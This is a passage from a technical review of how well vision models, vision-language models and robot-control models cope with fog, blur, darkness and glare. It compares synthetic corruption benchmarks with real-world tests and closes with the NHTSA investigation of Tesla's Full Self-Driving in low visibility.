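Here $\mathrm{acc}_1$ is the accuracy of model $f$ on the standard test and $\mathrm{acc}_2$ is its accuracy on the changed images. The function $\beta(x)$ gives the accuracy that an ordinary model with a standard score of $x$ would reach on the changed images. To find $\beta$, the researchers converted each accuracy $a$ to $\ln\frac{a}{1-a}$, which stretches the scale near 0 and 100%, and fitted a straight line to 78 models trained without a special robustness method. If the line predicted 68% for the first model in the example and 79% for the second (assumed figures), their effective robustness would be +7 and −3 points.

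A training method can also raise effective robustness by making the model less accurate on standard images. Taori and colleagues therefore use a second measure, relative robustness, which is how much accuracy on the changed images rises or falls when a developer adds the method to the same model. Adversarial training, for example, uses images altered to fool the model. On one of the video tests, models trained this way had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points but an average relative robustness of −8.5 points, so the training had, on average, made them less accurate on the video frames.

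On ImageNetV2, the standard score predicted the new accuracy almost perfectly. Several training methods gave models substantial effective robustness to image corruptions, meaning higher accuracy than their standard scores predicted, but little of it carried over to ImageNetV2. Among the models with special training or extra data, effective robustness to corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, so one accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other. Training on much more data helped by up to about 2 points, although one model trained on 300 million images gained nothing.

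This is strong evidence that robustness to corruptions does not carry over to natural changes in general. But none of the natural tests isolates fog, darkness or missed focus, so we can learn little from the study about whether synthetic fog predicts real fog. Taori and colleagues note that a specific corruption might still predict a specific natural change. Brightness and Gaussian blur were among the better predictors for the newly collected photographs, but models trained on either had no substantial effective robustness on those photographs.

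### Real Blurry Images

Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) replied in *The Many Faces of Robustness* by testing models on both synthetic and real blur. They collected 1,000 real photographs from 100 ImageNet categories by searching Flickr for category names together with the word "blurry". The table gives the percentage of images that ten models got wrong. The synthetic column averages the results for the four types of blur in ImageNet-C, and the clean column covers all 1,000 ImageNet categories.

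| Model | Clean | Synthetic blur | Real Blurry Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 65 | 58.7 |
| + training on more photographs first (ImageNet-21K) | 22.4 | 59 | 54.8 |
| + self-attention (layers that relate distant parts of an image) | 22.4 | 62 | 56.5 |
| + adversarial training | 46.2 | 74 | 71.6 |
| + speckle noise in training | 24.2 | 62 | 56.9 |
| + training images repainted in artistic styles | 25.4 | 61 | 56.7 |
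| + AugMix | 22.5 | 54 | 54.4 |
| + DeepAugment | 23.3 | 55 | 54.2 |
| + DeepAugment and AugMix | 24.2 | 45 | 51.7 |
| ResNet-152 (a larger model) | 21.7 | 58 | 54.3 |

Every method that lowered the error on synthetic blur also lowered it on the real photographs, and adversarial training raised the error on both. Of the 44 pairs of models with different synthetic scores, 41 rank in the same order on the real photographs. The other three pairs differ by at most 0.2 points on the real photographs, which is too small a difference to be meaningful with 1,000 images.

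The model trained with both DeepAugment and AugMix had a slightly higher error rate than plain ResNet-50 on clean images, but a 7-point lower error rate on blurry ones. Better accuracy on clean images therefore doesn't explain the improvement on blurry ones. This is good evidence that a method chosen on synthetic blur can help with real blur.

However, the same model's error fell by 20 points on synthetic blur and by only 7 on real blur. Excluding adversarial training, which is an extreme case, each one-point drop in error on synthetic blur went with a drop of about a third of a point on the real photographs. A developer who used the ImageNet-C result to predict the error rate on real blur would expect 45% and get 52%. The real photographs are not blurred versions of the ImageNet ones, so differences in the objects and the strength of the blur may account for some of this gap.

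Photographs that people describe as blurry probably include missed focus, camera shake and moving subjects, which nobody can tell apart without camera records. These photographs also test only blur, whereas fog and glare mainly lower contrast. A model that relies on outlines instead of fine texture could do better on blurry photographs but no better in thick fog, where the outlines disappear too.

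Hendrycks and colleagues call ImageNet-C "a controlled and systematic proxy for real-world robustness", a far broader claim than a test of blur can support. On the ImageNet-ES photographs, which test other real conditions, AugMix and DeepAugment slightly lowered ResNet-50's accuracy, although both helped on ImageNet-C. The ImageNet-ES result comes from one physical setup and may not hold in another.

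Hendrycks and colleagues also tested classifiers on shop fronts from Google Street View. ResNet-50's error rose only from 27.2% to 28.6% on images from an older camera system, but it rose to 56.7% on shops in France, because the model was trained on shops in North America. Neither AugMix nor DeepAugment helped much with the French shops, since synthetic distortions cannot show a model what French shops look like.

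The two groups therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Hendrycks and colleagues found gains where the real change affected texture and fine detail, as the synthetic corruptions do. Taori and colleagues mostly tested other kinds of change. Hendrycks and colleagues cite an analysis of ImageNetV2 in which correcting for statistical biases in the choice of photographs shrank the drop in accuracy from 11–14% to 3.6%. There is no obvious reason why training a model on distorted images would help with such biases. Both groups recommend testing models on several kinds of real change.

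### Choosing a better mix of corruptions

If a benchmark predicts only the changes it resembles, a more varied benchmark should predict more of them. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, tested this idea with 40 corruptions. They first measured how much any two of them overlap, meaning that training on one also helps with the other:

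$$O_{1,2} = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{R_2^{m_1}-R_2^{0}}{R_2^{m_2}-R_2^{0}}+\frac{R_1^{m_2}-R_1^{0}}{R_1^{m_1}-R_1^{0}}\right)\right\}$$

Here $R_2^{m_1}$ is the share of its clean accuracy that a model trained on corruption 1 keeps under corruption 2, and the superscript 0 marks a model trained only on clean images. In an invented example, a model trained only on clean images keeps 40% of its clean accuracy under blur, one trained on blur keeps 80%, and one trained on noise keeps 60%. Under blur, training on noise therefore gives half the benefit of training on blur. If, under noise, training on blur gives a quarter of the benefit of training on noise, the overlap is the average of 0.5 and 0.25, or about 0.38.

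The researchers used the overlaps to sort the corruptions into six groups, including blurs, lighting changes, colour distortions and fine-grained artefacts. They then measured how much accuracy 21 models lost to each corruption. The average correlation between losses was 0.67 for two corruptions in the same group, but only 0.10 for corruptions from different groups. A developer can therefore learn almost nothing about a model's robustness to lighting changes from its robustness to blur.

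Benchmarks that drew on more groups of corruptions predicted performance under natural changes slightly better. The average correlation with five natural test sets was 0.67 with six corruptions from two groups, 0.72 with one corruption from each of the six groups, and 0.75 with three from each. Two existing benchmarks, one of them ImageNet-C, averaged 0.65 and 0.70. Including many more corruptions from some groups than from others lowered the correlation, from 0.74 to 0.68 in the most unbalanced case.

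These gains are modest, and the natural sets again contain no separate test of fog, night or blur. Two of them consist of sketches and artistic renditions. The correlations also depend heavily on the measure of robustness. Laugros and colleagues found a correlation above 0.85 between each existing benchmark and ImageNetV2, whereas Taori and colleagues found 0.24 for image corruptions. Laugros and colleagues used the plain loss of accuracy, without subtracting what a model's standard score would predict, and their models range from the small ResNet-18 to a much larger ResNeXt-101. Their correlations are probably higher largely because better models lose less accuracy on both tests.

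The right measure depends on the decision. Someone choosing between two finished models wants the one that makes fewer errors in use, whether its advantage comes from robustness or general accuracy. Effective and relative robustness are more useful to someone choosing a training method, who needs to know whether the method itself helps.

### Synthetic and real weather on the same models

A more direct test compares synthetic and real versions of the same condition. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) did this for segmentation. They measured the mean IoU of models trained on the clear street photographs of Cityscapes, using both Cityscapes photographs with the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at severity 3 and ACDC, a set of Swiss recordings made in real fog, rain and snow and at night.

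| Synthetic test | Real test | Correlation | Share of variation accounted for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 corruptions | All of ACDC | 0.759 | 58% |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 | 75% |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 | 46% |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 | 12% |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 | 7% |

The snow result is good evidence that a synthetic test can rank models correctly even when it looks unrealistic. For fog, the synthetic score is of little use. The study lists about 26 combinations of network design and image-processing backbone trained on Cityscapes. With that many models, an observed correlation of 0.349 means the true value could be anywhere from about zero to 0.65.

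Models' scores on the frost corruption predicted their performance in real fog better than their scores on synthetic fog did. The frost corruption lays a semi-transparent picture of ice over the photograph and doesn't simulate distance or scattered light. Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that frost and real fog affect models in moderately similar ways. Another possible explanation is that the frost and real-fog scores both mainly reflect how good a model is in general.

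The brightness corruption makes photographs lighter, so its result isn't a fair test of synthetic night. A fairer test would be to darken the Cityscapes images and add sensor noise, as Park and colleagues did for indoor scenes.

None of these correlations adjusts for accuracy on clean images, so the 0.759 may partly reflect that some models are more accurate in all conditions. The real and synthetic images also show different streets, which adds differences unrelated to weather.

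Agnihotri and colleagues call the overall correlation strong and conclude that synthetic corruptions are generally a reliable proxy, though not for every type. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) repeats the comparison and counts even the weak positive correlations for fog and brightness as support for using synthetic tests instead of collecting real images. Correlations that weak don't justify the substitution. If a model's score in synthetic fog accounts for only 12% of the differences between models in real fog, a developer who needs a model for fog still has to test it in real fog.

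Making synthetic weather look more like real weather is sensible, but it doesn't settle whether a benchmark's ranking of models will hold in real conditions. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for programs that count people in crowds, adjusts its synthetic rain and snow to match labelled photographs of real weather. For each effect, it uses two measurements of appearance that distinguish real bad weather from clear conditions, and every severity level must fall within the middle 80% of the values found in the real photographs. According to the benchmark's documentation, this checks only selected image features, not whether rankings carry over to natural weather.

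### Corruptions a model has already seen

Hendrycks and Dietterich intended the corruptions in ImageNet-C to be unfamiliar to models trained on ImageNet's mostly clean photographs. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that these corruptions are now familiar to models trained on images from the whole web, which include plenty of blur, noise and heavy compression. A high score on ImageNet-C may therefore show that a model has learned these particular corruptions rather than that it can handle unexpected ones.

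The LAION-C paper offers three pieces of evidence that web image collections can already contain images like those in ImageNet-C. Searching LAION-400M, a public collection of web images, for the names of the corruptions and related terms quickly turned up photographs that resemble ImageNet-C images. Recent models also score similarly on ImageNet-C, while their scores still differ on the paper's own benchmark, LAION-C. Finally, the paper uses the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how differently a network represents two sets of images. The distance from LAION was about 40 for ImageNet-C and about 70 for LAION-C.

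The first piece of evidence shows that the training data contains such images, but not how common they are or how much they help. Scores could also bunch together because the models have become more robust in general, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. The distances show only that one benchmark is less like web images than the other.

Models trained on computer-generated images provide some indirect evidence that blur and noise in training photographs make a model more robust. In tests by Singh and colleagues, a ResNet-50 trained on real photographs kept 59% of its clean accuracy under synthetic motion blur. A version trained on generated images kept 13%, falling from 42.9% accuracy to 5.6%. In depth-based fog, the first model kept 73% and the second 54%. Singh and colleagues attribute the gap to the lack of blur and noise in the generated images. But the second model was also much worse on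 clean images, and generated images differ from photographs in other ways. A better test would be to train the same network twice on real photographs, once with all of them and once without the blurry ones.

Training on blurry images helps a model that will receive them in use. It is a problem only when someone treats the model's ImageNet-C score as evidence of how it will perform in conditions that are rare in web photographs, such as a pedestrian in fog lit by headlights.

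LAION-C does not test those conditions either. Its six distortions are deliberately artificial:

- mosaics made of other pictures
- digital glitches
- bent vertical lines
- overlaid geometric shapes
- stickers cut from other images
- a checkerboard of lighter and darker squares

The checkerboard is the distortion most like a change of lighting, although no real light source produces it. One large model trained on web images scored nearly 100% on undistorted images, 88% on the checkerboard and only 25% on the stickers. Further training on the distortions raised the checkerboard score to 98% and the sticker score to 67%, so the distorted images still contained enough information to recognise many of the objects. The benchmark is useful for testing how a model handles something new, but it can't replace a test in real fog or glare.

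### Why the prediction can fail

In the study by Agnihotri and colleagues, the correlation was 0.759 overall but only 0.349 for fog. The study also found that each model's worst score among the 15 predicted its result on ACDC slightly better than its average did. A developer who knows which conditions the camera will face should still look at the scores for those conditions separately.

**The test may stop before the model fails.** Fauzan and Surya showed this for five small vision-language models, whose accuracy collapsed only in computed fog thicker than ImageNet-C typically contains. Adjusting severity to typical real weather, as *CrowdCC* does, makes a test more representative, but the test can still stop too early. *CrowdCC* caps its rain and snow at the 90th percentile of the real photographs on the chosen measurements, and the worst failures may well occur in the most extreme tenth.

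Benchmarks test one factor at a time, but Drenkow and colleagues showed in simulation that combining corruptions can reverse the ranking of two models. The same plausibly happens in real photographs taken at dusk, but that experiment used only computer-generated corruptions.

**Synthetic corruptions leave out some of the physics.** There is good evidence that this can change how models rank. Müller and colleagues, for example, found almost no relation between models' rankings on disc blur and on coma. Missing physics may also explain the poor result for fog, but this is less certain. ImageNet-C's fog ignores distance, which is an obvious possible cause, but the severity level or the difference in streets could also contribute. Repeating the comparison with ACDC using depth-based fog would test whether distance is the cause, and Agnihotri and colleagues name the 3D corruptions as a next step.

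Training on more realistic simulated fog seems to help. *SynFog* (2024) simulates the whole process from the foggy scene through the camera to the finished image. Models trained to remove fog from these images worked better on two collections of real foggy photographs than models trained on Foggy Cityscapes or another synthetic set, whose results had artefacts and distorted colours. This supports simulating the physics, but the finding is about restoring images, not ranking models that recognise objects.

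**The model may have seen similar corruptions in training.** This is plausible for models trained on web images, for the reasons Li and colleagues give. None of the results above show how much of a high ImageNet-C score comes from this familiarity, or whether it changes how models rank under real conditions.

**People may have removed the hardest photographs.** In the natural test sets used by Taori and colleagues, human reviewers kept only images with correct labels. Reviewers normally have to recognise an object to confirm its label, so they probably removed photographs in which fog or darkness hid the object. Real Blurry Images probably has a similar bias, since someone had to know what a photograph showed to describe it online. If two models differ mainly on images that nobody could label, they will get similar scores on the test. Taori and colleagues did not measure the effect of this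 selection, so it is only a plausible cause.

Selecting images by what people can see is especially doubtful for dark images, because GPT-4o did better than people on them in the *DarkQA* tests. ACDC largely avoids this problem because its annotators did not have to rely on the foggy or dark image alone.

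## Have large pretrained models solved the problem?

Many developers now build vision systems by adapting a large pretrained model, also called a foundation model, to their own tasks. OpenAI's CLIP, for example, was trained on 400 million captioned images, about 300 times as many as in ImageNet's training set. Most vision-language models (VLMs) use a network of this kind to process images.

Large pretrained models lose much less accuracy than older ones under mild fog, noise and darkening. But they still fail on strong tests, and some of their good scores come from tests that use weak corruptions or include questions a model can answer without the image.

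### What more training images can and cannot do

A larger set of training images covers more conditions. In *FogDrive*, a detector recovered most of its lost performance after training on foggy images, so those images contained information it hadn't previously learned to use. A model trained on enough web photographs may learn to use that information without anyone collecting fog images for it. *LAION-C* makes this argument about blur, noise and compression.

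People also delete bad photographs before uploading, so severe blur and near-darkness are probably rarer on the web than in images from a robot's camera, though this is a reasonable guess rather than a measurement.

No amount of training can recover light that never reached the sensor. Suppose a model must decide whether a patch of $n$ pixels shows a dark coat or a pale wall. If both are equally likely and the model knows how bright each should be, the best accuracy it can reach is

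$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{d\sqrt{n}}{2}\right)$$

where $d$ is the difference in brightness divided by the noise of one pixel, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. In fog with a visibility of 100 m, the coat and wall from the earlier fog example have a $d$ of about 1 at 100 m. One pixel then allows at most 69% accuracy, but a coat that covers 100 pixels allows almost 100%. At 200 m, transmission falls from 2% to 0.04%, $d$ falls to 0.02, and the coat covers only 25 pixels. The limit is then 52%, barely better than a coin toss.

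Better training can therefore help a lot at 100 m, where the image still contains information that a weak model misses, but it can't help at 200 m, no matter how large the model is.

### CLIP and DINOv2 under nine corruptions

*Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much corruptions such as fog, defocus and noise affect CLIP and DINOv2. Both models turn an image into an embedding, a list of numbers that a classifier or other program can use. The researchers scale every embedding to length 1, so each one is a point on a sphere. If a corruption has no effect on the model, all versions of a photograph are at the same point.

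They applied each corruption at five evenly spaced strengths and computed the radius of the smallest ball that encloses all the resulting embeddings:

$$R = \min_{c}\,\max_{k}\,\lVert f(x_k)-c\rVert$$

Here $x_k$ is one version of the photograph, $f(x_k)$ is its embedding and $c$ is the centre of the ball. This measure, DivergenceRadius, is 0 if the embedding never changes and 1 if the embeddings spread evenly over the sphere. A measure based on the largest angle between two embeddings can score that worst case too low. For example, three embeddings spaced evenly around a circle are 120° apart, which scores only 0.75 out of 1.

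Neither DINOv2 nor CLIP was more stable overall. At the same model size, DINOv2 was less stable than CLIP under defocus, with an average radius of 0.146 compared with 0.108, but more stable under JPEG compression, with 0.038 compared with 0.084. If just two versions of an image determined the ball, a radius of 0.146 would mean an angle of about 17° between their embeddings. Larger CLIP models were generally less stable than smaller ones, but the larger DINOv2 model was more stable than the smaller one.

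Across the nine corruptions, DivergenceRadius had a correlation of between 0.89 and 0.94 with the average loss of accuracy. It needs no labels, so a developer could compute it on images from their own camera, though they would still need a realistic way to simulate the condition they want to test.

The table shows the accuracy of a CLIP and a DINOv2 classifier on clean images, and their average drop in accuracy in percentage points. Food101 is a set of photographs of 101 dishes.

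| Corruption | CLIP, ImageNet | DINOv2, ImageNet | CLIP, Food101 | DINOv2, Food101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 68.4% | 86.6% | 92.0% | 94.1% |
| Fog | −2.4 | −0.5 | −3.7 | −3.2 |
| Brightness | −2.1 | −0.9 | −3.6 | −3.3 |
| Gaussian noise | −2.4 | −0.9 | −5.4 | −4.4 |
| Frost | −7.0 | −3.0 | −12.7 | −9.1 |
| Defocus | −8.3 | −4.4 | −10.3 | −7.1 |

DINOv2 lost less in every row, but the comparison favours it. This DINOv2 model is nearly four times as large as the CLIP model, and its classifier was trained on labelled images from each collection. The CLIP classifier had no such training and picked the category name that best matched the image.

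The fog in this test was thin, so the loss of only half a point does not show that fog is a solved problem. Its density setting ran from 0.5 to 2.5. If the setting means the same as in ImageNet-C, whose corruptions Liu and colleagues follow, the weakest fog kept 67% of the photograph and the strongest 29%. The strongest would then match level 3 or 4 of ImageNet-C, and two of the five strengths would be weaker than level 1. By Fauzan and Surya's rough conversion, visibility in the strongest fog would be about 65 m, much higher than in the fog where their five small VLMs collapsed.

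The defocus was also mild, with a blur disc radius of 1 to 5 pixels, compared with 3 to 10 in ImageNet-C. Yet it reduced DINOv2's accuracy on ImageNet by almost nine times as much as the fog did. Even a very large pretrained model can be sensitive to slight blur.

### Vision-language models with and without the image

*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tests 11 open vision-language models (VLMs) with 4 to 30 billion parameters. It applies 42 corruptions at three severity levels, plus 7 simple edits such as flipping, for a total of 133 settings. Its main results are averages over nine of the models. It also repeats the tests without images, because a VLM can answer some questions correctly from the text alone, which makes it look more robust than it is.

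On 869 questions from MMBench, a general test of image understanding, the nine models averaged 88% with clean images and about 41% without images. Saxena and colleagues call this difference of 46.7 points the visual gain. They divide the accuracy lost under each corruption by the visual gain to estimate how much of the image's benefit the corruption removes.

The strongest darkening lowered scores by only 1.6 points, while the mildest glass blur, which displaces nearby pixels as textured glass would, reduced them by 8.1. Distortions of resolution and shape did the most harm, with one resampling effect lowering scores by up to 34 points. Turning the image upside down lowered scores by 10.3 points, more than all but three of the 42 corruptions did at their highest severity. Fog, defocus and motion blur were not among those three, so each lowered scores by less than 10.3 points on average, or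 under a quarter of the visual gain.

Saxena and colleagues conclude that severity is a poor guide to difficulty. Their results support a narrower claim, because "high" darkening and "low" glass blur are not measured on a common scale. Glass blur also did the most harm at its lowest level, which may mean that its three settings are in the wrong order. The small loss from darkening is encouraging, but *DarkQA* found much larger losses in images that were darker and had sensor noise.

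Larger models weren't consistently more robust. The 4-billion and 30-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL each lost more than a tenth of their accuracy in 3.8% of settings. The highest share was 9.8%, for the smallest InternVL3.5 model.

The visual gain was only 11.9 points on MMMU-Pro, a set of harder, exam-style questions. Qwen3-VL-4B did slightly better there on corrupted images than on clean ones, but it gained only 7 points from having the image at all, so this isn't a sign of robustness.

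### Driving questions that need no camera

The same problem is more serious in driving. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) introduced DriveBench, which has 19,200 frames and 20,498 questions about what is on the road, what other road users will do next, and what the car should do. It covers 17 settings: clean images, 15 types of image corruption, and text with no image.

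The main finding of *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) was that vision-language models (VLMs) often give plausible answers even when the image is degraded or missing. The paper describes this as a considerable dependence on language priors, meaning what a model expects from its training text and the wording of the question.

A model can score well on some driving questions without using the image. In one multiple-choice set about the behaviour of vehicles, about 78.6% of the correct answers are "Going Straight", according to *Robust Driving QA through Metadata-Grounded Context and Task-Specific Prompts* (2025). A program that always gave this answer would get the same score in sunshine, in thick fog or with no image at all, but it would be wrong whenever a vehicle was turning.

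Subtracting the score a model could get without seeing the image gives a fairer comparison. Suppose a model scores 85% on clear images and 80% in fog (invented figures). Always answering "Going Straight" scores 78.6%, so seeing the clear images adds only 6.4 points. Fog removes 78% of that gain, though it lowers the score by only 5 points.

DriveBench dates from January 2025, so its scores don't describe current models. Its lopsided answers remain a problem for any model tested on it. A newer benchmark, USB, tests driving on unstructured roads under 20 changes in lighting, weather, sensor reliability and blocked views. It grades the model's reasoning as well as its decision, which should make lucky guesses easier to spot.

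### GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 in difficult robot scenes

In *RoboStressBench*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 16 VLMs, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1, on scenes a robot might encounter. The benchmark has 7,183 examples in four groups: difficult materials such as glass, unusual viewpoints, poor lighting, and crowded or partly hidden objects. The researchers took 2,927 examples from existing datasets, collected 1,660 from the web and their own cameras, and made the remaining 2,596 by editing ordinary photographs with AI image editors. Six annotators checked the labels.

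The table shows the percentage score overall and for the four kinds of bad lighting. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model, had the highest overall score.

| Model | Overall | Whole image too dark | Part too dark | Whole image too bright | Part too bright |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 43.2 | 38.4 | 45.6 | 34.5 | 57.7 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 58.1 | 55.3 | 59.2 | 61.8 | 71.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 44.8 | 44.3 | 46.6 | 45.6 | 54.1 |
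| GPT-5.5 | 46.2 | 41.8 | 53.4 | 54.4 | 65.9 |

Strict marking partly explains these very low scores. In about 61% of the examples, the model must locate something with a point or a box. In the main scores, a box counts as correct only if its overlap (IoU) with the correct box is at least 0.95. An otherwise perfect box of 100 by 100 pixels fails if it is 3 pixels too far to one side. Only 15% of GPT-5.5's boxes met the 0.95 threshold, but 80% met the usual threshold of 0.5. It also answered 80% of the multiple-choice questions about spatial relations correctly.

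The researchers limited every answer to 64 tokens, or roughly 50 words, which left little room for a model to reason step by step. This may have put GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 at a disadvantage.

Wu and colleagues compared the open models on the same scenes before and after editing, because a low score under bad lighting might only mean that the question is hard in any light. The results combine all four kinds of difficulty.

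| Model family | Original image | Edited image | Share of the original score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 51.0% | 35.5% | 30% |
| Qwen3.5 | 53.5% | 36.8% | 31% |
| Qwen3.6 | 64.3% | 40.1% | 37% |
| InternVL3.5 | 10.0% | 9.9% | 1% |

The newest Qwen family's score fell the most on the edited images but was still the highest. InternVL3.5's score barely fell because it was already very low on the unedited images. Without paired results on unedited and edited images for GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1, we can't tell how many of their errors come from the difficult conditions.

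The edited images are also an imperfect substitute for real ones. An image editor that darkens a kitchen doesn't simulate photon noise or the camera raising its gain, and it may change other details that the annotators overlook.

Wu and colleagues also used image editing as a remedy. Their system, StressDART, identifies the main problem in an image, has an AI editor correct it, and gives the VLM both the original and the edited image. This raised Qwen3-VL-4B's score from 43.2% to 49.0%. However, the editor can invent or remove details, and some answers changed from right to wrong. An invented detail could make a robot reach for an object that isn't there, which would be worse than stopping.

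### Models that control robots

A vision-language-action (VLA) model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements for a robot. A small visual error can move the gripper to the wrong place, as happened when Jin and colleagues dimmed the lamps in their cube-stacking test.

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested ten such models in LIBERO, a simulator with tasks such as picking up a can of soup. They changed one condition at a time:

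- For light, they varied the colour, direction, highlights and shadows.
- For noise, they distorted the images with effects such as jitter and Gaussian blur.
- For the camera, they moved the external one up to twice as far away, shifted it around the scene or turned it by 2 to 10°. They did not change its focus or exposure.

The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

| Robot model | Normal | Light | Noise and blur | Camera position |
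|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 4.4 | 19.3 | 1.1 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 59.1 | 25.3 | 4.3 |
| π0-fast | 85.5 | 73.0 | 75.8 | 66.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 85.8 | 76.7 | 59.7 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, external camera only | 95.3 | 68.2 | 51.4 | 16.8 |
| Average of all ten models | 90.6 | 61.0 | 50.8 | 28.5 |

Of the three changes, moving the camera lowered every model's score the most, by 62 points on average. Noise and blur lowered scores by an average of 40 points, and light by 30. This order depends on how strong the researchers made each change. Doubling the camera's distance is a drastic change, and there's no common unit for comparing it with a red lamp.

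OpenVLA-OFT normally uses a camera on the robot's wrist as well as an external one. Removing the wrist camera barely affected its normal score but increased the drop caused by changed lighting from 11 to 27 points. The wrist camera is close to the object, so its view changes less with the lighting. When Fei and colleagues blacked out only the external camera, three models still completed 43 to 67% of their tasks. When they blacked out all cameras, success fell almost to zero.

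Combining two changes lowered OpenVLA-OFT's success rate more than the separate results would predict. For example, if each change alone leaves 80% of the normal success rate, independent effects would leave 64% when both are present. In 2,000 trials per combination, the actual success rates were consistently below predictions calculated this way. A robot that passes separate tests for light and noise may therefore still fail when both change.

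Further training on more than 20,000 successful runs in more varied scenes improved a version of OpenVLA-OFT from 55.6% to 92.8% with a moved camera and from 78.6% to 89.3% with noise. The training and test scenes came from the same simulator, so the gain on a real robot may be smaller.

### Searching for the worst light

Random changes may miss rare but dangerous lighting. Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Eva-VLA*, therefore searched for the lighting that harms a robot most. They added a spot of light whose brightness at a point $z$ is

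$$L(z)=I\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert z-(x,y)\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $(x,y)$ is the centre, $\sigma$ the radius and $I$ the peak brightness. At a distance $\sigma$ from the centre, the added light has fallen to 61% of its peak. A program tried ten spots per round for 50 rounds and moved towards those that changed the robot's actions or made it fail. The limits on the spot ruled out an image that is completely white or black.

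The next table compares success rates under changed light in both studies, with the failure rates from *Eva-VLA* converted to success rates. For the first three models, the success rates under normal conditions come from *LIBERO-Plus* and are within 3 percentage points of those in *Eva-VLA*.

| Robot model | Normal | *LIBERO-Plus*, changed light | *Eva-VLA*, random spot | *Eva-VLA*, worst spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
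| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 4.4% | 62% | 37% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 85.8% | 74% | 52% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 59.1% | 87.5% | 65.5% |
| π0.5 | 96% | Not tested | 95% | 88% |

The two studies report different results for the same models. OpenVLA nearly always failed under the lighting changes in *LIBERO-Plus* but completed 37% of its tasks even under the worst spotlight in the other study. OpenVLA-OFT did better in *LIBERO-Plus* than under a random spotlight, while UniVLA did much worse. A model's measured robustness to lighting therefore depends heavily on which lights the tester moves or adds, and a developer shouldn't rely on either study's figure alone.

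π0.5 handled both kinds of spot far better than the other three models. That is real progress on this test, but it doesn't extend to every physical change. When the search rotated objects into awkward positions instead, π0.5 failed 86% of the time.

The worst-case search is more useful for finding training examples than for estimating how often a robot would fail in use, since few kitchens have a lamp in the worst position. Training π0.5 on the lighting conditions that the search found cut its failure rate under the worst light from about 12% to 6%. Liu, Ruan and colleagues also used extreme lighting to make a real robot arm fail, which supports the simulated finding that lighting can cause failures, but not the simulated failure rates.

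### How much of the gap is left

The best estimate of the improvement comes from tests that gave old and new models the same images. In the depth-based fog that Singh and colleagues used, DINOv2 lost only slightly more than half as much accuracy as ResNet-50. But DeiT III, trained only on ImageNet, did almost as well, so most of this improvement didn't depend on web-scale data. It probably came from better network designs and training methods.

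The improvement is much harder to estimate for commercial VLMs. *RoboStressBench* shows where GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 (both current in spring 2026) tend to fail, but it has no category for fog, missed focus or motion blur. *VLM-RobustBench* covers all three, but it simulates them digitally and tests only open models.

The biggest gap in the evidence is on thick fog, missed focus and motion blur recorded by a real camera. A good test of large vision-language models would use photographs of the same scenes in clear air and at several measured visibilities, with known exposure settings. It would include each question without the image, to expose guessing, and an option to decline to answer, since a model's confidence may not fall when fog hides everything. For safety, whether the largest models are better at declining matters at least as much as whether they can read a slightly foggier picture.

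## What have failures of deployed systems shown?

When fog or glare makes an image unreadable, a deployed system should detect the problem and warn its operator or stop. It may instead warn too late or not at all, as US investigators suspect Tesla's driver-assistance software of doing. It may also reject images that are still usable, as an eye-screening system did in Thai clinics.

### The investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving

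Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. FSD relies only on cameras to perceive the road ahead. When Tesla began removing radar in mid-2021, it added a system to detect when the cameras' view is degraded.

The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation of about 2.4 million Teslas in October 2024. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes that happened after a Tesla using Full Self-Driving (FSD) entered an area where conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust reduced visibility. In one, the car killed a pedestrian, and another caused a reported injury.

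In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a step it must take before a recall, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system* (2026). The analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles and nine crashes, including the original four. The number of deaths remains one.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-2021 | Tesla begins to drop radar and introduces degradation detection |
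| 28 November 2023 | Fatal crash |
| 27 June 2024 | Tesla reports the fatal crash to NHTSA |
| 28 June 2024 | Tesla starts developing an update to its degradation detection |
| 17 October 2024 | NHTSA opens the investigation with four crashes |
| 18 March 2026 | NHTSA upgrades the investigation, now with nine crashes |
| 2 July 2026 | NHTSA sends Tesla 24 further requests for information |

NHTSA also changed its description of the problem. In 2024, it was investigating whether FSD reacts properly to poor visibility. By 2026, the alleged defect was that FSD fails to detect when its view is impaired and fails to warn the driver.

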